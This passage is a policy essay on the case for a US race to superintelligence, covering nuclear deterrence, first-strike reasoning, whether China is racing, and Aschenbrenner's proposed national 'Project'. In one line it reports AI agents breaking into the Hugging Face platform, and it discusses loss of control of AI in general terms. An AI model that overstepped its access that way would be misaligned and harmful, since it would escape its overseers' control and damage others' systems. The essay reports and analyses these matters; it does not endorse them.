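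The war also supports him less than the casualty figures suggest. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that the coalition won with so few casualties because its new technology met an opponent who made serious mistakes. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. Two divisions of US Marines fought mainly with 1960s tanks that lacked the army's advanced sights and armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. Biddle also drew on computer simulations of one battle, known as 73 Easting, which analysts could rerun with one factor changed. He concluded that without the Iraqi errors, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the high numbers experts had predicted. He didn't think the errors alone explained the result, though, since many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without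 losing so heavily.

A superintelligence might supply skill as well as technology, by planning operations and training troops better than any general. That seems plausible, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for it. A war against China would also be different because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq had none.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He argues that a lead of a couple of years would then mean "complete dominance". None of these systems exists in the form he describes. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how many obstacles could slow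 progress, but he still finds it "clear" that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

### Four claims in the case for racing

Mateusz separates four theses that advocates of an American race tend to treat as one:

- *Theoretical possibility:* someone could develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- *Beneficial US hegemony:* it would be good for the United States to get that advantage, other things being equal.
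- *Practical attainability:* the United States can get it in the present situation, and soon enough to justify a huge investment.
- *Optimality of racing:* trying to build such AI is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if rivals react with hostility.

A person can believe in the theoretical possibility and still oppose racing. An official in Washington might be certain that superintelligence could one day make the United States all-powerful, and welcome that. She should still reject a crash programme if she thinks superintelligence is decades away or easy to copy. Even if she expects American scientists to succeed within five years, she may fear that China would respond with its own crash programme, and that both countries would then neglect safety and lose control of what they built.

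She may even expect the United States to win and still think racing is a mistake. As Mateusz points out, a country can finish an arms race further ahead of its rival but worse off than if neither had raced. Someone can also doubt that the advantage is attainable without thinking AI is safe, because an AI system could badly damage civilisation without reliably helping one side to rule it.

Aschenbrenner's military argument concerns only the theoretical and practical claims, so a critic can accept everything he writes about drones and still reject The Project.

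### Strong countries that lost

Mateusz tests the practical claim against wars the United States lost to much weaker opponents. It had far better technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to secure the governments it wanted. He also cites Iraq, though the 2003 invasion toppled the regime within weeks and the failure came afterwards. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. He concedes the comparison is imperfect, partly because no modern state has much to gain there.

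These cases show that a country can have the power to destroy an enemy without being able to govern its people. An advocate can reply that the United States held back much of its force, and that it would only need to stop China from building a rival superintelligence, not govern it, which is a smaller task than remaking Afghan politics. That reply is fair, but it lowers the goal from world domination to disarming one country, and disarming a nuclear power is hard in other ways.

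A country may also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that American leaders didn't want to start another war and doubted the public would tolerate such a strike. Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing never explain what the United States would do with its lead.

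### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In the same interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or intercept the missiles in flight.

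Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew detected the other. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine has failed. AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them.

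Specialists disagree about how long submarines will remain hard to detect. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) assessed the technologies most often expected to expose them, including quantum sensors and space-based radar. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and that the gain is gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that navies can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect their submarines. By contrast, according to an article from City St George's, University of London (2025), networks of AI-guided machines, together with satellites that detect ripples and temperature changes on the surface, will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide.

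A forecast about the coming decades presumably assumes that science will continue at roughly its present pace. Pruet and colleagues suppose instead that, from 2030, AI makes the science of undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. The tenfold rate is an assumption, but the thought experiment shows how an intelligence explosion could invalidate Sanchez's conclusion even if he is right about today's technology.

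*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the obstacles to a disarming nuclear strike are mostly costs, and that overcoming them wouldn't require exotic science. Dense constellations of radar and laser satellites could find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones could follow the submarines, and interceptors in orbit could stop any missiles that survived the strike. If AI did most of the engineering, a country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford all this by the mid-2030s.

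His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending costs ten times as much as attacking. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a country that strikes first can cheaply shield itself from retaliation. But that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the retaliating side could add decoys that cost much less than either.

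Aschenbrenner's evidence for missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. Protecting the whole United States from Russia or China would be much harder. Intercontinental missiles travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, and defenders have under 30 minutes to pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy mentions a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

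In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a country could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, for example by smuggling small bombs into an enemy's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, by Winter-Levy's estimate, and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons.

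Fearon admits that he can't rule out an invention that would defeat any deterrent, such as AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders. But he thinks racing to build such AI would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that power.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for the decision to strike first. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, π the probability that the strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which means that

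V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

I can be ignored because it is small next to the loss of several cities. At even odds, disarming the rival must be worth as much as the damage the attacker risks. With a 90% chance of success it only has to be worth a ninth as much, and with a 99% chance a ninety-ninth. The required value is therefore eleven times lower at 99% than at 90%, but no government could tell which chance it had, because nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine and launcher in another country. The Gulf War also shows how wrong military forecasts can be. Biddle found that the best published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten.

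The paper then applies similar reasoning to a race for AGI, but here D drops out of the decision to race. The model assumes that the loser ends up with almost nothing and can't retaliate, and that one player's waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. Racing therefore remains attractive no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. This result depends heavily on the assumption of total domination. If the loser still has a few working submarines to retaliate with, the winner has to consider D again before trying to dominate it.

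### From designs to weapons, and from leaders to followers

A superintelligence might design a superb weapon in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build factories, train crews and change military plans. Fearon thinks the thousands of decisions involved would slow this work because the people making them have different goals and information. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of the delay, and he thinks economic growth in the tens of percent a year is plausible. If the leader grew 30% a year and a rival that started at the same size grew 3%, the leader's economy would be twice as large as the rival's after three years and about ten times as large after ten. Twice the output is a great advantage in a conventional war, but even a 1,000-fold advantage has not been enough to disarm North Korea.

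Delay alone doesn't close the gap, because the follower has to build factories too, but it does give the follower warning. Other governments can see new satellites and missile defences going up, and many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, which a country can deploy without AI as good as the leader's.

The follower may also get the AI itself. Mateusz cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose r1 model nearly matched OpenAI's o1 and came out only weeks later. (How far behind China is now is a separate question.) Aschenbrenner is just as worried, and warns that Chinese spies could steal a finished automated researcher. China could then use it to start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps a faster one if it took fewer precautions. By his account, then, being first is worth little unless the laboratories can keep their secrets.

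### Hacking and a very fast explosion

Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive without new factories, even before anyone deploys them widely, because superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's armed forces. Software spreads in seconds, and the victim might see no construction beforehand to warn it.

Cyberattacks on nuclear forces, however, mostly disable systems temporarily, as Fearon notes, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. The attacker also can't test its code on the real network without risking discovery. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Mateusz adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear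 programme, took years of intelligence work as well as clever code. He wrote that in 2025, and AI has since become much better at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects AI to confuse or delay such a system instead.

The possibility of a very fast intelligence explosion is a better reply, because it weakens several objections at once. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, "windows of vulnerability" open. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Better AI analysis of data that spies and satellites already collect would be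 especially hard for a rival to notice. But the attacker's own institutions may not keep up either. A president would have to trust an untested system within weeks of its invention, and would be risking the country's cities if it failed.

On present evidence, it is unproven that a lead of a few months would be decisive in practice, and it looks rather unlikely unless the intelligence explosion is very fast. A decisive advantage is more plausible with a lead of several years that nobody can close by theft.

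### Too small to dominate, large enough to frighten

The United States could also win the race but gain an advantage that isn't decisive. For example, it might be able to destroy most but not all of China's nuclear weapons. Nuclear strategists disagree about what that would be worth. Many academics think it would be worth almost nothing, because even a surviving tenth of an arsenal could devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

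A partial advantage could be enough to frighten the other side. In the formula above, raising the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 90% cuts the prize needed to justify it to one-ninth. Chinese planners could do the same calculation, and since they wouldn't know the true probability, they would have good reason to assume the worst.

A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, move its mobile missiles faster, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Each step makes the deterrent harder to destroy but an accident more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race leaves governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate. The country that is behind could also try to sabotage or attack its rival's AI programme before the gap grows.

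If neither side has an important advantage, nuclear deterrence works about as well as it does now. If one side's advantage is overwhelming, resistance is hopeless, and a war might be short or never start. If the advantage is significant but not overwhelming, the weaker side can still do terrible damage but has reason to think it soon won't be able to, while the stronger side knows that its lead may not last. Because both sides then have a reason to hurry, this situation may carry the greatest risk of war. A decisive advantage could still be worse in the long run, depending on who held it and what they did with it.

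Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely even then. He worries more about a crisis over something like Taiwan, in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the danger in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer than a long, opaque one. Her remedy depends on rivals showing each other what they have, and governments that believe the winner will take everything are unlikely to do that.

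Those governments' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that a leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Pimpale likewise expects governments to start changing their nuclear plans before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors. Claims that the first superintelligence will bring total dominance could therefore make war more likely even if they are false.

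## Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Much of the American case for a crash programme rests on what Chinese leaders want. People who say that China is racing can mean at least three things:

- China competes in AI. Its government and companies want to match or beat American ones.
- The Chinese government aims at superintelligence, and not only at useful AI.
- The Chinese government would aim at superintelligence whatever the United States did.

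The national framing depends on the last claim, or on the slightly weaker claim that Beijing would start racing once its leaders thought superintelligence was near, even if Washington had merely let American companies carry on. If Beijing would start a crash programme only in response to an American one, The Project would create the rival that its supporters want to beat. Nobody seriously disputes that China competes in AI, but there is much less evidence for the other two claims.

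### What the government has planned

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan's goal was competitive, but a country can lead the world in AI without trying to build superintelligence.

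Later plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's 2025 AI+ initiative, modeled on an Internet+ initiative from ten years earlier, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It sets targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which China could meet with models well behind the frontier.

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it need not refer to the automated researcher that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

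The Party's own commentary on the plan supports the same conclusion. Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays on what people need as AI gets stronger, includes one by Yang Jianlei on how China should develop the technology. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production, in the Marxist sense, and denies that people really want to develop a separate kind of mind. He wants China to abandon what he calls the Western "aesthetics of violence", meaning the habit of using ever more computing power and electricity. He would rather have Chinese models learn from practical problems supplied by the country's millions of factories.

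Officials have followed through on AI adoption. Over 30% of large industrial companies use AI, according to industry ministry figures that reach English readers only through second-hand reports, such as *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* from Bulgaria's Pogled.info. Nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in schools, and Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of teaching a year, according to *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. In November 2026, three government bodies published a roadmap that treats computing as basic infrastructure, alongside water pipes and the power grid, according to Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*.

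Besides applications, the industry ministry wants to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings behave. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI will need a body with which to act in the physical world. He could therefore see investment in humanoid robots as a route to AGI, where an outsider would see industrial policy.

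Spending doesn't show whether China is racing for superintelligence either. One of the state's largest known investments is in semiconductors. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A government would want more advanced chips whether it meant to train a superintelligence or to put a decent model in every factory.

### What leaders and laboratories say

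*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an article by the head of a government research academy, reports that Xi Jinping has chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI and treats its development as a strategic question for the country. This is good evidence that China is determined to compete. But in *People's Daily*, China's top planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving whoever had them first permanent control of it.

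Party outlets take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on *Qiushi*'s website after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Zhong (2026) called loss of control a real risk and cited the break-in as proof that America pays too little attention to safety. *People's Daily* had already published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026). The interview's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026) in China Daily, is subtitled "Better slow than sorry" and carries a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's own.

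Zeng's view isn't government policy. Zhong's answer to the Hugging Face incident is to keep developing AI while speeding up its governance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers *Qiushi*'s November warning about an intelligence explosion the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs notes that it doesn't call for a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is the main thing," according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*. He would restrict only systems that might escape their design limits or change their own goals.

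This refusal to slow down does not prove that there is a race, because someone who expects AI to be a better steam engine has no reason to slow down either.

Company leaders talk about AI more as Americans do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further, calling AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". These statements are the best evidence that somebody in China is trying to build superintelligence. Wu's statement seems to conflict with the impression jacquesthibs reports that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in anything beyond it. However, chief executives in China, like those in the US,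 may say such things partly to impress investors.

The Party also has its own motive for caution. Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party*, 2026). In November the *New York Times* ran an opinion article that predicted a Chinese clampdown on the country's own AI companies. The state-run Global Times ridiculed the prediction in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, which contrasts China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to slow down "arbitrarily". But fear of losing power could also make the Party less cautious, since it might decide to build the most powerful system itself if it worries about AI in private hands.

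### Proposals for global governance

Chinese leaders regularly propose international cooperation on AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for openness, safe and controllable systems, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. His government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025 and has launched an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that Beijing and Washington agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI.

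A government that feared an uncontrolled race would make proposals like these, but so would one that was behind and wanted to catch up, since openness helps whoever has more to learn. Zhong's article ends by opposing the "generalisation" of national security in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about measures such as America's chip controls. The proposals would be better evidence of restraint if they included limits on China's own laboratories.

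### Outbuilding America and stealing the algorithms

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner focuses more on what China could do than on what it was doing at the time. He argues that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, it has a clear path to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms.

He first argued that Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which were a few years behind the best but of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a chip that American laboratories had used widely. He estimated that Huawei's version gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip, so a cluster that cost an American company $100 billion might cost China $200–300 billion, which a determined state could pay. He admitted that his case was weaker on quantity, because nobody knew how many of these chips China could produce.

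He thought electricity would matter more than chips. The trillion-dollar cluster he envisioned would draw 100 gigawatts, and in ten years China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' total.

Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, gives the most detailed reply in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She argues that Americans keep mistaking China's resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of the advanced chips and memory needed to turn that electricity into computing. She adds that China has less electricity per person, but this seems irrelevant, since a government can send power to a data centre without giving everyone an equal share. Her argument about chips is much stronger, and Yang agrees from the Chinese side. He lists dependence on foreign high-end training chips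 among the country's main bottlenecks, two years after Aschenbrenner wrote that 7-nanometre chips would be enough.

A difference in scale may reconcile the two. The largest data centre operating in September 2026 drew about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, around a hundredth of what Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would need. American companies already struggle to find enough power for data centres of that size, while Chinese companies struggle to get chips. If clusters grow a hundredfold and China can get enough chips, its power stations could give it the advantage he expected.

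Qian is equally sceptical about talent and data. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much, and because they lack computing power, their researchers can try fewer ideas. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and the big Chinese platforms don't share their users' posts. Laboratories in both countries therefore start with much the same data, drawn from a mostly Western internet.

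These facts don't rebut Aschenbrenner's argument about theft. He thought better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American laboratories as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that Chinese spies could steal them almost at will. China would still need chips to use stolen algorithms, but if it stole a model's weights, it could skip the training and use all its chips to run the finished model.

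### Several gaps, and what each measures

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1. Many Americans concluded that their lead had vanished, though DeepSeek had trailed the preview of o1 by four months. R1 showed that a small Chinese company (DeepSeek has about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff) could quickly reproduce an important advance on limited hardware, but not that it could have made the advance first.

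Epoch AI, Stanford University's AI Index and the testing company Artificial Analysis have since published figures relevant to the gap. The figures differ widely because they compare different things.

| Measure | Result | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | China 7 months behind on average since 2023, with gaps from 4 to 14 months | Dates when each country's released models reached the same score on many tests | Models that companies keep to themselves |
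| Stanford's 2026 AI Index, performance | Best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 | Ratings from users who vote between two anonymous answers | Tasks too hard or too long for such a vote |
| Stanford's 2026 AI Index, investment | $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025 | Private investment in AI companies | State funds, and what large companies spend out of their own revenue |
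| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | 58 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46.3 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro | The best American model and the best open one | Chinese models that aren't open |

The 2.7% figure is the easiest to misread because ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so percentage differences between them mean very little. The top models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and a model with a 40-point lead wins roughly 56% of the votes. Users who ask for help with an email may well be unable to tell two good models apart, even if only one of them could carry out a week of research.

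The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. METR's time horizons are doubling about every four months, so a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long.

The investment figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because China relies more on state money. But even doubling or tripling Stanford's figure for China to account for this would leave American investment many times larger. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised in total with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

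Readers also sometimes mistake the lag of open models for China's lag. Developers of an *open-weight* model publish its weights so that anyone can download and run it. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, but it counted American open models, such as Meta's Llama, and left out closed Chinese models. By September 2026 the top open models were Chinese, with Xiaomi ahead of Zhipu and Moonshot, so the two lags are closer than they used to be. But if a Chinese company stopped publishing its best model, the open-model lag would grow while China's stayed the same.

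None of these measures shows how long the United States could pause before China overtook it. Amodei assumes in his September 2026 essay that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead. That would be true if Chinese laboratories progressed independently, but they partly follow American work, from using published ideas to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Yang complains that China has grown used to "follower-style innovation" and is good at engineering in directions that others have set. Chinese laboratories may therefore slow down if American ones do. No one knows by how much, but China would probably need at least seven months to get ahead.

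### The case that the race story misreads China

Transformer concludes from the evidence on plans, money and attitudes that American companies and officials have projected their own ambitions onto China. Its best point about actions is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's chips in one place, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly contrasts a Chinese leadership intent on control and domestic adoption with an America intent on the technology itself.

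In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find nothing close to the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, though they note that they can only judge China's public behavior. They also point out that the US government has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under some conditions, which would be strange in a race for survival.

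The two works aren't independent. Both rely on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues, one of whom wrote the Transformer article.

A bigger problem is that, by some of their tests, the United States isn't racing for superintelligence either. The United States hasn't centralised its computing power, and Transformer itself describes Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan as focused on the wide adoption of American technology. Yet American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. If China reached it, a company like Alibaba or DeepSeek might do so before the government took an interest. Evidence that Beijing has no AGI project is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, though Chinese companies' shortage of chips and money is still an obstacle.

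China's preferences may also depend on its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That explains their focus on applications well, but it also implies that they might choose differently if they had more chips.

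### How quickly intentions could change

Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he wants Washington to plan for a full Chinese effort anyway. He compares China to Google. OpenAI looked far ahead when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but Google turned its attention to the problem and was a serious rival within a year and a half. He thinks it would be reckless to wait for proof, because a government can change its mind much faster than anyone can build a lead.

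This is the best reply to Transformer, and it works even if everyone has read the Five-Year Plan correctly. The comparison with Google is less convincing when it comes to resources. Google already had huge data centres, chips of its own design and many of the world's best AI researchers, so it only needed to decide, while China would also need to obtain the chips.

How much warning the United States would get of a Chinese push for superintelligence depends on how China went about it. Factories for more advanced chips would take years to build, and American intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing them. Moving existing chips into a few large clusters might take months, and stealing a finished model could take less time. If the United States needs two years to secure its laboratories, it could wait for signs of new factories before starting, but signs of theft would come too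 late. This is a reason to protect the laboratories now, whatever Beijing intends. It is a weaker reason for a crash programme to build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also doesn't show that China would race regardless of what the United States does. He expects the Party to recognize the importance of advanced AI when it sees dramatic leaps in capability, the automation of software engineering, and American companies worth $10 trillion. All of these would come mainly from the United States. So by his account, China's intentions depend on American progress, and China would have less to react to if the United States slowed down. He could answer that American companies will make this progress with or without a national project, which is true as long as nobody restrains them.

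Some signs suggest that Chinese thinking responds to what Americans do. After Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model, Li (2026), who works at a Chinese institute for international relations, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that such breakthroughs might intensify geopolitical competition. Yang argues that pressure from abroad has pushed China to look for breakthroughs of its own. When the Trump administration opened its Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Rendall and colleagues fear that the race story could in this way bring about the race it describes. A few remarks can't show how the Politburo would decide, but they are evidence against the idea that China's course is fixed.

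### Telling a race from wide use

Official language fits either aim, so it helps to look for choices a government would make only if it wanted superintelligence enough to give up something else for it.

| What to watch | A state racing for superintelligence | A state pursuing wide use | China by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Takes them from customers and puts them in a few huge training clusters | Spreads them across clouds, factories and public services | No concerted move to centralise |
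| Best models | Keeps them secret and guards their weights | Encourages companies to publish or sell them | Leading companies still publish strong open models |
| Official targets | Milestones in capability, such as automated AI research | Rates of adoption and productivity | Mainly adoption |
| Researchers | Moves them into closed projects and restricts their travel | Leaves them in companies and universities | Mostly in companies, with some limits on travel |
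| Losses | Pays for enormous training runs with no product in view | Pays for tools that businesses will use | Long-term research alongside much support for applications |
| An American slowdown | Keeps going and tries to overtake | Carries on with applications, with less to copy at the frontier | Not yet tested |

No single row of the table would be enough to show that China is racing for superintelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, but a government might do that just to protect trade secrets. Military use isn't a reliable sign either. An analyst told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to speed up its decisions, but models far short of superintelligence could do that.

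Chips are the most useful thing to watch because they are scarce, bulky and use a lot of power. So far China has had too few for its choices to reveal much, since a government that can't get enough chips may look as though it prefers modest models. If China's supply grew several times over and officials still sent most of the chips to factories, hospitals and schools, that would be strong evidence that they had wanted wide use all along. If they instead sent the chips to one or two guarded sites whose models nobody outside could use, the claim that Beijing aims at superintelligence would be much more plausible.

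## The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner would not wait to see where China sends its chips. He wants the United States to assume a full Chinese effort, and he thinks only the government can lead the response. He never sets out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is probably only a few years away.
2. The first country to have it will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
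3. An authoritarian rival, most likely China, will compete for it.
4. A long lead gives the leader time to make superintelligence safe, and a short lead doesn't.
5. No treaty would hold in a tight race, because each side could gain too much by cheating.
6. Private companies can't keep superintelligence secure, shouldn't command it, and won't coordinate a slowdown among themselves.
7. Therefore the government must lead the effort to build it.

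The evidence on timing, decisiveness and China's aims is mixed, and whether a treaty could hold is a separate question. That leaves the claims about leads and private companies. The conclusion also requires an unlisted claim that a government would do better than the companies. Aschenbrenner is less sure of this than of the other claims. He isn't confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best".

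### What The Project would look like

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the AI laboratories to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under contract. He thinks outright nationalisation is possible but doesn't expect it. The government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies might form a joint venture, and the laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. He compares the merger to the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

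The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility the government protects against eavesdropping. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the government would guard the data centres against sabotage or attack.

Congress would also provide oversight. The Manhattan Project was so secret that even the vice president didn't know about it. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. He says little more about checks and balances, although he thinks The Project's competence and organisation may matter more than anything else. He complains that almost nobody has worked on them.

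Companies would have a larger role in the project than they usually have with weapons of mass destruction. Contractors make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished weapon. Aschenbrenner also expects companies to develop civilian uses freely once the initial danger has passed. He uses Boeing as a model, since it built long-range bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

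Abroad, the inner alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement would also check how the United States used its power. Other countries would get the offer modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says China would get its offer once it is clear that the United States will win. This would give China less reason to attack American data centres in desperation. But China would have no offer until then, during the most dangerous part of the race.

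### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive. He predicts that the government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027/28, whether or not anyone likes the idea. But he also calls this project, which he names The Project, the only sane option and wants it to start early. These claims require different evidence, because whether the government will take over AGI development is a separate question from whether it should.

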